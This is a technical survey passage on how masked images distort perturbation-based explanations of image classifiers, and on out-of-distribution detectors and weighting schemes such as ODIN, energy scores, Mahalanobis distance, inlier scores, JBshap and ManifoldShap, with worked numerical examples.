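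Raising γ from 0 to 0.9 made the sets roughly three to four times as large. A larger set covers more of the new background and contains more of the original picture, so it should survive a transplant more often even if high confidence doesn't indicate reliability. ConvAD's sets are the largest in every column, which probably accounts for some of its advantage here. Chanchal and colleagues make the same point about a modified version of layer masking, whose explanations transferred well between networks but often contained most of the image.

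The table also shows that the effect of a relative threshold depends on the fill value. At γ = 0.9, filling with the minimum value required almost twice as many pixels as filling with zero, for the same network and photographs. The sets of pixels also differed in location. Chanchal and colleagues measured their overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two sets' areas. For ReX with the four ordinary fills, the average score over all values of γ was between 0.50 and 0.65 on ImageNet, depending on the network, and between 0.31 and 0.39 on PASCAL VOC.

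In one photograph of an ibex, EfficientNet-V2 returned "ibex" for the sets found with all four ordinary fills, but none of those sets included any part of the animal, whereas ConvAD's set did. Kelly and colleagues, citing earlier tests, report that ReX's sets almost always lie inside or overlap the area people mark as the object, so the ibex may be an unusual case. Still, all four sets passed the test the search applied, and a user who saw only the class and its probability would have had no reason to reject them.

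## Other detectors of out-of-distribution images

Besides confidence, researchers use many other scores to detect out-of-distribution images, including scores computed from the raw logits, the network's internal features or a separate model. Any of these could replace confidence in a filter for masked images, but their developers mostly tested them on whole photographs from datasets the classifier wasn't trained on.

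### Cut-offs, false positives and AUROC

A detector computes a score s(x) that should be high for images like the training data, and flags an image if its score is below a cut-off. The cut-off usually comes from clean, in-distribution images. A common choice is the value that 95% of them exceed. The false positive rate is the share of out-of-distribution images that also exceed it. (The name reflects a convention that treats in-distribution images as the positives.)

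The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on a cut-off. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, interpret it as the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three clean images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three masked images score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The clean image scores higher in eight of the nine clean-masked pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. A cut-off just below 0.6 keeps every clean image and lets through one of the three masked images. Random scores give an AUROC of about 50%.

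Both measures score how well a detector separates masked images from clean ones. This is of little use to LIME, because nearly all of its 1,000 samples are masked. A detector with a false positive rate of 4% would leave it about 40 samples, and a perfect detector would leave it none. A filter for explanations has to rank masked images against one another, and a high AUROC for separating masked images from clean ones doesn't show that a detector can do this.

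### Scores from the logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed confidence itself, s(x) = max_c p_c(x), as a baseline. Their CIFAR-10 network was on average 72% confident about unfamiliar photographs of scenes, but confidence still detected them with an AUROC of 95%. The handwritten-digit classifier that was 91% confident about random noise reached an AUROC of 90%, because it was usually even more confident about real digits. So confidence can rank images usefully even when the value itself is misleading. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described this baseline as hard to beat.

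ODIN, the method of Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, combines temperature scaling with a small change to the image. If S(x; T) is the confidence at temperature T, ODIN computes its score in two steps:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

s(x) = S(x̃; T)

The first step shifts every pixel value by ε in the direction that makes the leading class more probable. This tends to raise the score more for in-distribution images, which widens the gap. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues used T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0012. At such a high temperature all C classes have nearly equal probabilities, and the score before the pixel shift is approximately

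S(x; T) ≈ (1/C) · [1 + (z_max − z̄) / T]

where z_max is the largest logit and z̄ is the average of all of them. ODIN therefore measures how far the leading class stands above the average class, whereas ordinary confidence depends mostly on its closest rivals. With only two classes, the temperature doesn't change the ranking of images, so any improvement has to come from the pixel shift.

For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on crops of unfamiliar photographs, ODIN cut the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. On the harder pairing of CIFAR-100 and resized photographs, it cut the rate from 82.2% to 44.3%. Liang and colleagues tuned T and ε on 1,000 images from each out-of-distribution collection. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the search for ε so that it no longer needs these images.

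The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards:

s(x) = −E(x) = T · ln Σ_c exp(z_c / T)

With T = 1, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give an energy-based score of 4.17. Subtracting 5 from each logit lowers the score to −0.83 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues show a case where this sensitivity to the size of the logits helps. A network's confidence was 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for an unfamiliar one, while the energy-based scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of confidence reduced a CIFAR-10 network's average false positive rate from 51.0% to 33.0%. On photographs of textures, however, it reduced the AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%.

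Liu and colleagues argue that energy follows the probability density of the images. However, the usual training loss depends only on the class probabilities, so two classifiers with identical probabilities have identical losses but can assign very different energies to the same image. Energy tends to track familiarity in trained networks, but nothing guarantees that it does so for a masked image.

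### Distances between features

A network's hidden layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its features h(x). The Mahalanobis score measures how far these lie from the average features μ_c of the nearest class:

s(x) = max_c −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how widely the features of the training images vary. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A deviation of 2 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the distance along the first feature and 2²/0.25 = 16 along the second. The score penalises a deviation less if training images often vary in the same way. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) changes the pixel values slightly, as ODIN does, then computes the score at several layers and combines the results.

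The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the class averages and covariances as a way to avoid storing the features of every training image. Nearest-neighbour detectors do store them, and use the distance to the k-th closest training image:

s(x) = −‖h(x) − h(x₍ₖ₎)‖

In *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hornauer and Belagiannis also use the closest training image to show which parts of a picture are unfamiliar. They subtract one image from the other pixel by pixel and train a second network to produce these difference maps from the classifier's features. On a masked image, the map would probably highlight the hidden area, whose location is already known.

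### Density and reconstruction

Density models and reconstruction models score images without using the classifier. A density model learns the distribution of training images and scores a new image x by its log-density, s(x) = ln p(x). A reconstruction model learns to reproduce training images and gives a new image a higher score when the reconstruction error is smaller, for example s(x) = −‖x − r(x)‖², where r(x) is the reconstruction.

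Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that densities from deep generative models are unreliable for detecting out-of-distribution images, which sometimes get higher densities than familiar ones. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) write in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that this can happen when the background dominates an image's simple statistics.

Reconstruction can also be slow. In one set of tests, a detector based on a diffusion model, which removes noise from an image in many small steps, took 4.8 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for a Mahalanobis detector. Checking LIME's 1,000 samples would take about 80 minutes with the diffusion-based detector and 12 seconds with the Mahalanobis detector.

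### How masks would affect each score

The formulas suggest how each score would respond to three kinds of mask. These are predictions, not measurements.

| Score | Black patch over the object | Blurred patch over the object | Scattered black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | Falls unless the surroundings or the outline favour one class | Falls less, since colours and layout remain | Stays high if "crossword puzzle" takes a clear lead |
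| ODIN | Falls as the leading logit drops towards the average | Falls less | Stays high if one logit is far above the average |
| Energy | Falls if the logits shrink together, even if the probabilities stay the same | Falls somewhat as fine detail disappears | Can rise if the edges produce a large logit |
| Mahalanobis | Falls, but only slightly if training images also vary widely in darkness | Falls mostly in layers that respond to texture | Falls sharply in early layers, which respond to edges |
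| Nearest neighbour | Falls unless some training images have similar dark areas | Falls less, since the features stay closer to the original | Falls unless the features resemble those of real crosswords or grids |
| Density or reconstruction | May rise, because a plain area is easy to predict | May rise for the same reason | Probably falls, because the edges are hard to predict |

The experiment in *What Pixels Are Enough?* gives some support to the prediction for blur and feature distances. A transformer's summary of a masked image stayed much closer to its summary of the original with a blurred fill than with a grey one.

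Published measurements cover only parts of this table. *DisCoPatch* (2025) presents a detector based on the batch statistics of an adversarially trained network and reports tests on damaged ImageNet photographs. The average AUROC was 98.8% for Gaussian blur and 96.6% for pixelation. For JPEG compression the average was only 81.8%, and AUROC fell from 83.6% at the mildest setting to 78.1% at the strongest, so greater damage doesn't always make an image easier to detect. These tests damaged whole photographs, so the detector might respond differently to a blurred patch. Still, the results show that a detector can be very sensitive to blur, which disturbs many classifiers less than a black fill does.

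Test images with scattered masks also exist. *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* (2025) laid grids of masks over 1,014 images from one collection and 3,117 from another. More grids meant smaller masks, so these images could help test how a detector responds to mask layout. The most detailed evidence on small, local artefacts comes from Anthony and colleagues' study.

### The Invisible Gorilla study

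Anthony and colleagues found that detectors often recognise an artefact more easily if its colour resembles that of the region the classifier relies on. They named this finding after a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts, and many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later research found that people, too, notice an unexpected object more easily when it resembles what they are watching.

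They trained classifiers on images without a certain artefact and then tested whether detectors flagged images that contained it:

| Images | Classifier's task | Artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Enlarged heart or no findings | Added squares covering 1% of the image |
| Skin photographs (ISIC) | Malignant or benign | Ink marks and colour charts |
| Metal nuts and pills (MVTec) | Type of defect, if any | Ink marks |

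The study covered 40 detectors with 3,795 settings in total. Thirty work on an already trained classifier. Of these, 13 use its output or penultimate layer and 17 use hidden features. Another five detectors change how the classifier is trained, and five use a separate model. The classifiers were a ResNet18, a VGG16 and a ViT-B/32 transformer, each trained 25 times.

The researchers defined similarity by the distance between average colours, written as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255. Skin lesions averaged (176, 116, 77) and red charts (222, 52, 57), a distance of √(46² + 64² + 20²) ≈ 81. Black charts were about 124 from the lesions. Charts counted as similar if the distance was below 90. Maps from seven explanation methods indicated that the classifier focused on the lesions.

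The X-ray experiment gives the clearest evidence that the classifier's region of interest matters. With ordinary X-rays, where the heart looks bright, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was on average 6.3% lower for dark squares than for bright ones. The researchers then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers. With these classifiers, the AUROC was 4.3% lower for bright squares than for dark ones. Both tests used the same kinds of squares, so the change to the hearts must have caused the reversal.

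On the skin photographs, red ink counted as similar to the lesions, and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar. The table shows the AUROC in percent, first for red ink and then for the other colours.

| Detector | ResNet18 | VGG16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 69.8 → 68.7 | 60.1 → 59.8 | 69.2 → 69.1 |
| ODIN | 72.8 → 72.4 | 67.9 → 66.0 | 71.3 → 70.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.7 → 70.1 | 83.7 → 62.1 | 82.2 → 70.3 |
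| Mahalanobis | 77.0 → 63.6 | 80.0 → 52.4 | 79.5 → 69.4 |

With VGG16, the Mahalanobis detector was fairly good at detecting red ink but almost random on the other colours. Classifier confidence performed about the same on every colour, but never very well. With ResNet18, the average drop in performance across ink and charts was 7.1 percentage points for detectors that use hidden features and 1.5 points for those that use the output or penultimate layer.

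The result for red ink is less certain than the 25 training runs might suggest, because only 22 images had red ink alone, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black. Repeating the training shows how much the classifiers vary, but not how much the result would change with other red-ink images.

The effect was smaller for the colour charts, which appeared in many more images. The Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 96.7% for charts with similar colours to 95.4% for those with dissimilar colours. The researchers also recoloured the charts digitally, turning similar ones black and giving dissimilar ones the average colour of a lesion. The gap between similar and dissimilar colours remained, at 96.1% against 93.8%, so differences between the photographs can't fully explain it. On the original charts, classifier confidence had an AUROC of only 57.5% for similar colours and 55.4% for dissimilar ones.

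How well a detector works also depends on its settings. Anthony and colleagues chose the best setting for each kind of artefact, which isn't possible without knowing what artefacts to expect. At some layers of the ResNet18, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black ink.

They suggest that the effect arises because artefact colour mainly changes features that already vary widely among training images. The Mahalanobis score gives such changes little weight, as in the example with variances of 4 and 0.25. To test this, they removed the five feature directions that best distinguished similar from dissimilar colours. On the ResNet18, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 63.6% to 75.8% for dissimilar ink and hardly changed for red ink. But removing ten directions made detection much worse, and another detector, XOOD-M, did worse even with five removed. Varying the colours of the training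 images had inconsistent effects.

### Consequences for the choice of fill

The study didn't test explanation methods, so its implications for masks are inferred. If a detector responds to the colour of a patch relative to the object, it can flag the same mask with one fill colour but not another, even if both distort the classifier's output equally. In a skin photograph, a reddish patch might trigger the detector more easily than a black one.

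LIME's default fill could make this a problem within a single image. Each hidden superpixel gets its own average colour, so a detector may be more sensitive to some hidden regions than to others. A filter using that detector would then discard images more often when those regions are hidden, which could bias the attributions in the same way as a confidence filter.

The fill that triggers the fewest flags might be the colour that the detector misses most often, so choosing it would not solve the problem. A better check is to apply the same masks in several colours and see whether the detector ranks the masks in the same order for each colour.

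The effect probably matters most for small patches. Anthony and colleagues excluded charts covering 10% or more of the image because detectors found them easily whatever their colour. A 35×35 sliding patch covers only 2.4% of a 224×224 image, whereas LIME and RISE typically hide about half of the image. With so much hidden, a detector might flag nearly every sample, leaving the filter little basis for deciding which to keep.

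### Unusual images and distorted outputs

An explanation method needs a measure of how far the output for a masked image is from the ideal value u*, the average output over all plausible contents of the hidden region. Even a detector without any colour bias would not measure this, because it estimates how unusual the masked image is.

A classifier's output can be right even when the image is unusual. A photo of a dog with a strip of the plain wall beside it blacked out is unlike any ordinary photograph, but a probability of 0.9 for "dog" may still be right. The energy score can even flag a change that has no effect on the explanation. In the earlier example, subtracting 5 from every logit lowered the score from 4.17 to −0.83 without changing any class probability.

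Images that look ordinary can also give misleading results. Realistic grass painted over a hidden region may pass every detector, but it can still raise the classifier's probability of "giraffe" above the average across everything that might have been there.

The skin photographs show that how easily an artefact is detected can be only loosely related to how much it reduces accuracy. In slides by Anthony and colleagues, the ResNet18's accuracy was 90.8% on clean images and 74.3% on images with artefacts. Purple ink lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points and black ink by 9, although both were in the harder-to-detect group. Across ink colours, the correlation between the loss of accuracy and the Mahalanobis AUROC was only 0.39. That figure is imprecise because it comes from four colours, and the marked photographs may also have shown more difficult lesions.

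Anthony and colleagues argue that a detector should flag such images even when the prediction is correct, because a prediction that is correct by luck is not trustworthy. That makes sense in a clinic, where a doctor can examine the flagged cases. An explanation method has no one to examine them, so it loses a measurement whenever a filter discards a valid sample.

Detecting wrong predictions doesn't necessarily identify artefacts either, since hiding the evidence for a class should change the prediction. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors as a separate task from detecting out-of-distribution images, and confidence distinguished correct from incorrect predictions on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 93%.

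The position paper *Supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection* objects more broadly to using a classifier's scores. Training a network only to tell cats from dogs doesn't teach it to recognise that an aeroplane is neither, so it may classify the aeroplane confidently. Someone can also build a model that behaves differently on masked inputs, so its own scores are not an independent check. A separate density or reconstruction model doesn't depend on the classifier, but it evaluates only the image and can't show whether the classifier's output was distorted.

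## Weighting masked images by how typical they look

An explanation method can keep every masked image and use a detector's score to give less weight to those that look unlike the training data. Qiu and colleagues did this for RISE, the sliding patch and LIME, because a cut-off treats all accepted images alike and is hard for users to set. Weighting also keeps images that hide an important region, which a confidence filter tends to discard.

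### The probability of a class in a typical image

Qiu and colleagues replace the target-class probability of a masked image x′ with the probability that x′ belongs to class c and also comes from the training distribution:

p(c, in | x′) = p(c | in, x′) · p(in | x′)

The first factor is the classifier's output f(x′). The classifier was trained only on in-distribution images, so its probabilities apply only if x′ is also in-distribution. A separate detector supplies the second factor.

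The equation is an exact rule of probability, but its left side isn't quite what an explanation needs. The full probability of class c also includes the case where the image is out-of-distribution:

p(c | x′) = p(c, in | x′) + p(c, out | x′)

Dropping the last term means assuming that an out-of-distribution image can't show the class. Black squares scattered over the background of a dog photograph almost certainly make it out-of-distribution. The joint probability of "dog" is then close to zero, even if the dog is in full view and the classifier recognises it.

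### The inlier score

The detector is a separately trained network that scores images by cosine similarity. The cosine of two lists of numbers a and b is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Networks of this type usually compare an image's features with a direction learned for each class.

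Qiu and colleagues then rescale the similarity so that the original image x gets 1 and a completely grey image gets 0. With k(·) for the similarity, the inlier score of a masked image is

s(x′) = [k(x′) − k(grey)] / [k(x) − k(grey)]

If the similarities are 0.8 for the original, 0.2 for the grey image and 0.5 for the masked one, the score is (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5.

This places the masked image halfway between the other two. The score is only a stand-in for the probability in the equation, because a halfway score doesn't mean that half of such images come from the training distribution.

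The scale also differs between photographs. If an unusual original has a similarity of only 0.3, a masked copy with a similarity of 0.25 again scores 0.5, although the similarity has fallen by just 0.05. A masked copy with a similarity of 0.35 would score 1.5, which would have to be capped at 1 to serve as a probability.

A network separate from the classifier computes the score, so the classifier's overconfidence can't affect it. But the weighting also discounts a masked image by the same amount for every classifier, even though black patches disturb ResNet-50 much more than ViT-S.

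Training the detector is an extra cost that the original LIME and RISE avoid, and it requires suitable training images.

### The changed formulas

The product of score and probability takes the place of the probability alone. For RISE, the importance of pixel λ becomes

S(λ) ≈ Σᵢ sᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ) / (N · E[M])

where sᵢ is the inlier score of the image under mask Mᵢ. For the sliding patch, the original image has a score of 1, so the importance of region i becomes

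aᵢ = f(x) − s(x′ᵢ) f(x′ᵢ)

where x′ᵢ is the image with region i covered. The same substitution in LIME makes the linear model predict sᵢyᵢ, the reduced probability, where it used to predict yᵢ.

In the two-region example, suppose hiding either region gives a score of 0.5. Hiding both gives a fully grey image, which always scores 0.

| Visible regions | Target-class probability | Inlier score | Product |
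|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The importance of each region changes as follows, if LIME weights all four images equally:

| Method | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 0.6 → 0.75 | 0.1 → 0.5 |
| LIME | 0.65 → 0.575 | 0.15 → 0.325 |
| RISE | 0.85 → 0.65 | 0.60 → 0.525 |

Region A still ranks first, but B, which hardly affects the classifier, now looks far more important under the sliding patch and LIME. RISE's scores are now closer together.

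### Which errors the weight can correct

The sliding-patch formula can be rearranged to show where B's extra importance comes from:

f(x) − s f(x′) = [f(x) − f(x′)] + (1 − s) f(x′)

The first term is the ordinary importance. The second adds importance when masking makes the image look unusual, and it is largest when the classifier remains confident. Suppose a mask covers an irrelevant patch of wall and the target-class probability is 0.9 both before and after masking. The patch's importance should be zero, but if the masked image has a typicality score of 0.5, the formula gives 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.45.

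LIME has the same problem. If a classifier returned 0.9 for every masked image, no region would affect its output, but with the inlier scores in the table, LIME would still give both regions an importance of 0.45.

Multiplying a probability by a score between 0 and 1 can only lower it. Recovering the ideal value u*, the average over all plausible contents of the hidden region, requires a score of u*/f(x′). If the mask itself has lowered the probability from an ideal 0.6 to 0.3, the correct factor is 2. A score of 0.5 lowers it further, to 0.15. The sliding patch then gives an importance of 0.75, compared with 0.6 without the weight and a correct value of 0.3.

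Weighting by the inlier score can help when a mask raises the target-class probability. If the ideal value is 0.15 and the mask raises it to 0.3, multiplying by an inlier score of 0.5 corrects the error exactly. But the inlier score measures how typical the image looks, so it will equal the required factor only by coincidence.

Weighting can also obscure a real effect. In Fong and Vedaldi's photograph of a truck, where hiding the bumper raised the probability of "truck", an inlier score of 0.8 would change the bumper's importance from −0.133 to +0.037. That might remove an artefact, but if the classifier really did treat the bumper as evidence for another class, the new sign is wrong.

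RISE is less exposed to these errors because it never subtracts a masked probability from the original one. Weighting by inlier score changes its map only when some masked images score higher than others, since a uniform score would shrink every pixel's importance by the same factor. RISE hides about half of the image each time, so large differences in score would have to come mostly from which parts are visible.

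### Results on photographs

Qiu and colleagues' results for RISE are mixed. They used the deletion score, which measures how quickly the target-class probability falls as the most important pixels are removed, with lower values being better. The weight improved the score by about 3% on ImageNet with a ResNet50 (from 0.116 to 0.113) but worsened it by about 13% on PASCAL VOC (from 0.187 to 0.212).

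The sliding patch also became worse at locating objects on PASCAL VOC. The bonus for unusual images might explain this. If a patch on the background lowers the inlier score, the background gains importance even when the patch doesn't change the classifier's output.

The weight gave the best results in the 7.4% of cases where RISE had failed, returning nearly the same map whatever the image showed. For these cases on ImageNet with a ResNet50, it raised pointing accuracy (the share of maps whose highest point lies on the labelled object) from 0.794 to 0.952.

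This is a large gain, but it may reflect the detector more than the classifier. RISE can produce the same map for every image if the classifier returns almost the same probability under every mask. In that case, the original map is just an average of the random masks. Multiplying by the inlier score weights this average by the detector's response, and a detector trained on similar photographs will probably respond most strongly when the object is visible.

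An invented example shows how this could happen. Region A contains a dog, region B is background, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 whichever regions are hidden. The inlier score is 1 with both regions visible, 0.8 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0 with neither. Without the weight, RISE gives A and B the same importance, 0.9. With the weight, A gets (0.9 + 0.72)/2 = 0.81 and B gets (0.9 + 0.27)/2 = 0.585. The weighted map favours the dog, but only because of the detector. Comparing the weighted maps with maps made from the inlier scores alone would show how much the classifier contributed.

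Qiu and colleagues also ran a study with 39 people, using images they had chosen because the maps with and without the weight differed visibly. The study therefore can't show how often users would notice an improvement on ordinary images.

### A deletion score with the same weight

The deletion test also relies on masked images, so Qiu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Deletion+. It multiplies the target-class probability at each step by the inlier score of the partly deleted image, then computes the area under the resulting curve.

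Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the whole image, 0.6 with half of it removed and 0.3 with all of it removed. The area under this curve is 0.60. If the inlier scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, the weighted probabilities are 0.9, 0.3 and 0, and the area falls to 0.375. A lower value on Deletion+ than on the original test is therefore not evidence about the explanation's quality, and explanations can only be meaningfully compared with each other on the same test.

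Even those comparisons are biased towards the weighted methods. An explanation can lower its Deletion+ score by giving the highest ranks to regions whose removal makes the image look least typical to the detector, and Qiu and colleagues' method uses the same detector to decide which regions are important. If the detector responds to something irrelevant to the classifier, that error affects both the explanation and its score.

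Using a second, independently trained detector for the test would reduce this overlap but wouldn't eliminate it, because both detectors might respond to the same edges and colours. *Generating Perturbation-based Explanations with Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), a conference paper by the same team, continued this line of work.

### Evidence as one score among four

A measure of typicality can also be added to other scores in a search for important regions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, build up a set of visible regions one at a time. At each step they add the region that most increases the sum of four scores:

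- Confidence is meant to keep the visible part close to the training distribution.
- Effectiveness rewards regions whose features differ from one another.
- Consistency measures how closely the features of the visible part match the target.
- Collaboration is high when the rest of the image, without the chosen regions, matches the target poorly.

The confidence score comes from an evidential network, which assigns each of K classes an amount of evidence eₖ that is never negative:

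confidence = 1 − K / Σₖ (eₖ + 1)

With 10 classes and total evidence of 90, the sum is 100 and the confidence is 1 − 10/100 = 0.9. If there is no evidence for any class, the sum is 10 and the confidence is 0.

Unlike softmax confidence, evidential confidence measures the total amount of evidence, regardless of how it is divided among the classes. The probability of class k in such a network is (eₖ + 1)/Σⱼ(eⱼ + 1). If all 90 units of evidence support "dog", its probability is 0.91, whereas if each of the ten classes has nine units, every probability is 0.1. The evidential confidence is 0.9 in both cases. In principle, it can therefore distinguish a familiar but ambiguous picture, which has plenty of conflicting evidence, from an unfamiliar one with very little.

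Whether it does so depends on training. The loss that Chen and colleagues give is

loss = ln Σₖ (eₖ + 1) − ln(e_y + 1)

where y is the correct class. This is simply −ln of that class's probability. Suppose eₖ + 1 is 91 for the correct class and 1 for each of the other nine. The probability is 0.91 and the evidential confidence is 0.9. Multiplying all ten values by 10 leaves the probability and the loss unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.99.

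The loss therefore doesn't determine how much total evidence an image should receive, and it has no term that trains the network to assign little evidence to masked images. This formula doesn't guarantee that the score will reliably recognise out-of-distribution regions, although Chen and colleagues say it does.

### How much the evidence score contributes

They tested combinations of the four scores on 2,000 Celeb-A faces and 600 CUB-200-2011 bird photographs. The insertion score in the table measures how quickly the classifier's output for the target class rises as image regions are revealed, most important first, so a higher score is better.

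| Scores in the search | Faces, deletion | Faces, insertion | Birds, deletion | Birds, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 0.3161 | 0.1795 | 0.3850 | 0.3455 |
| The other three | 0.1074 | 0.5735 | 0.0632 | 0.7169 |
| All four | 0.1054 | 0.5752 | 0.0613 | 0.7262 |

Confidence does badly by itself, which is unsurprising because it doesn't depend on the target class, so a region can look typical of the training data without supporting that class. Adding confidence to the other three scores improves all four results, but only slightly. For example, deletion scores fall by 2% for faces and 3% for birds.

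Giving confidence more influence made the results worse. All four scores normally have a weight of 1. When Chen and colleagues raised the weight of confidence to 20 on the bird photographs, the deletion score more than doubled to 0.1333 and the insertion score fell to 0.5979. At a weight of 100, they were 0.3198 and 0.4059, close to the results for confidence alone.

The small gain could come from avoiding a few misleading masked images, but the tests don't show this directly. They fill hidden regions with zeros, so a region can also score well because it works better against a black background.

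The mathematical argument for the search gives another reason to expect the confidence score to contribute little. Chen and colleagues argue that their objective is submodular, meaning that a region adds less value when more regions are already visible. If such an objective also never decreases as regions are added, choosing the best region at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. Their proof assumes that adding one small region changes the confidence by approximately zero. If that were true, the confidence score would hardly influence which region the search selects.

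### From evidence to entropy

The follow-up method LIMA, which Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, describe, calculates confidence from the classifier's own probabilities:

confidence = 1 + Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ / ln C

where C is the number of classes. The score is 0 when every class has the same probability and 1 when a single class has all of it. This removes the need for an evidential network.

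It also gives up that network's potential advantage. Entropy depends only on how the classes share the probability, so it can't distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. Suppose a classifier assigns a masked photograph of a bird a probability of 0.95 for "crossword puzzle", and the other 999 ImageNet classes share the remaining 0.05 equally. The entropy-based confidence is about 0.92, so the score would rate this artefact as very reliable, although Chen and colleagues again say that it keeps the selected regions close to the training distribution.

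The confidence score has little effect on LIMA. The weights are 20 for consistency, 5 for collaboration, 0.05 for confidence and 0.01 for effectiveness, so raising confidence from 0 to 1 adds as much to the total as raising consistency by 0.0025. The four scores have different natural ranges, so the weights alone don't measure their influence, but the researchers also described confidence as a weaker, auxiliary criterion based on their ablation experiments.

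On average, LIMA improved the insertion score by 36.3% and the deletion score by 39.6% over earlier methods. Because confidence has such a small weight, the gains probably come much more from the other scores, the choice of regions and the search. The later paper also drops the claim that the objective is submodular, because regions can reinforce one another or reduce the score.

### Shapley values multiplied by density

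Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, use a product similar to Qiu and colleagues'. A Shapley value needs a number for every possible set S of visible features. Their method, Joint Baseline Shapley (JBshap), uses

v(S) = f(x_S, b) · p(x_S, b)

where b holds the fill values for the hidden features and p is the probability density of the resulting input.

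To estimate the density, they train a detector to distinguish real data from masked data. If it gives an input a probability r of being real, the density is proportional to r/(1 − r). In an experiment on census data, they limited r to between 0.01 and 0.99. The estimated density could still vary by a factor of about 9,800, so a few high-density inputs can dominate the calculation.

The product protects explanations against a deliberate trick. Someone can train a model to behave differently on unusual inputs, so that an explanation method sees harmless behaviour while the model remains biased on real data. If two models f₁ and f₂ satisfy

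|f₁(x) − f₂(x)| · p(x) ≤ ε

for every input x, their values of v(S) can't differ by more than ε, because v(S) is exactly this product. A change confined to very improbable inputs therefore has little effect on the explanation.

Yeh and colleagues tested this with a sex-biased network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They fine-tuned it to reverse the effect of sex for unusual inputs while leaving its predictions unchanged for more than 99% of the test data. The importance of sex then became negative under an ordinary Shapley method, which would have hidden the bias, but fell only slightly under JBshap.

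The image experiment compared JBshap with ordinary baseline Shapley values for a ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet photographs. It used two versions of the deletion test, in which lower scores are better. One version used the classifier's output multiplied by the density, and the other used the output alone.

| Method | Output × density | Output alone |
|---|---|---|
| JBshap | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| Ordinary baseline Shapley | 0.270 | 0.504 |

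JBshap wins when the test includes the density and loses when it doesn't. This raises the same concern as Deletion+, where an explanation scores higher for predicting the detector's response. Yeh and colleagues suggest that JBshap highlights pixels that affect both the output and the density. In one picture of an alligator, it highlighted mainly the head, while the ordinary method highlighted the whole animal. It would be hard to tell which parts of the JBshap map explain why the classifier's output was "alligator".

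The detector adds little to the computing time. Training it took about 74 seconds, whereas calculating the Shapley values took about 1,800 seconds per image with either method.

### When density hides the only relevant feature

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, give a simple case in which multiplying by density fails completely. Two independent features x₁ and x₂ follow standard normal distributions, and the model uses only the first:

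f(x) = exp(x₁²/2)

The density of the two features is

p(x) = exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2) / 2π

In the product, the terms in x₁ cancel:

f(x) · p(x) = exp(−x₂²/2) / 2π

As x₁ moves away from zero, the model's output rises at the same rate as the input's probability falls, so their product depends only on x₂. A Shapley value based on this product gives x₁ zero importance, although x₁ is the only feature the model uses.

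Real images won't cancel so neatly, but the example shows that density weighting can reverse a conclusion even when the density is known perfectly, so a better detector wouldn't solve the problem.

### Averaging only over typical inputs

Taufiq and colleagues propose an alternative called ManifoldShap. It draws several possible contents for the hidden features, keeps only the inputs that fall inside a region Z of typical data, and averages the model's output over those:

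v(S) = E[f(X) · 1(X ∈ Z)] / P(X ∈ Z)

Here the visible features stay fixed, and 1(X ∈ Z) is 1 if X is in Z and 0 otherwise. The simplest version of the method draws the hidden features independently of the visible ones.

ManifoldShap divides by the share of inputs inside Z, so it leaves atypical inputs out of the average instead of counting their outputs as zero. Suppose three possible contents give outputs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, and only the first two are typical. ManifoldShap returns (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8. Without this adjustment, the result would be 1.6/3 ≈ 0.53, as though the model had rejected the class on the third input. In the earlier example of a mask over an irrelevant patch of wall, every output is 0.9, so the average stays at 0.9 and the mask correctly gets an importance of zero.

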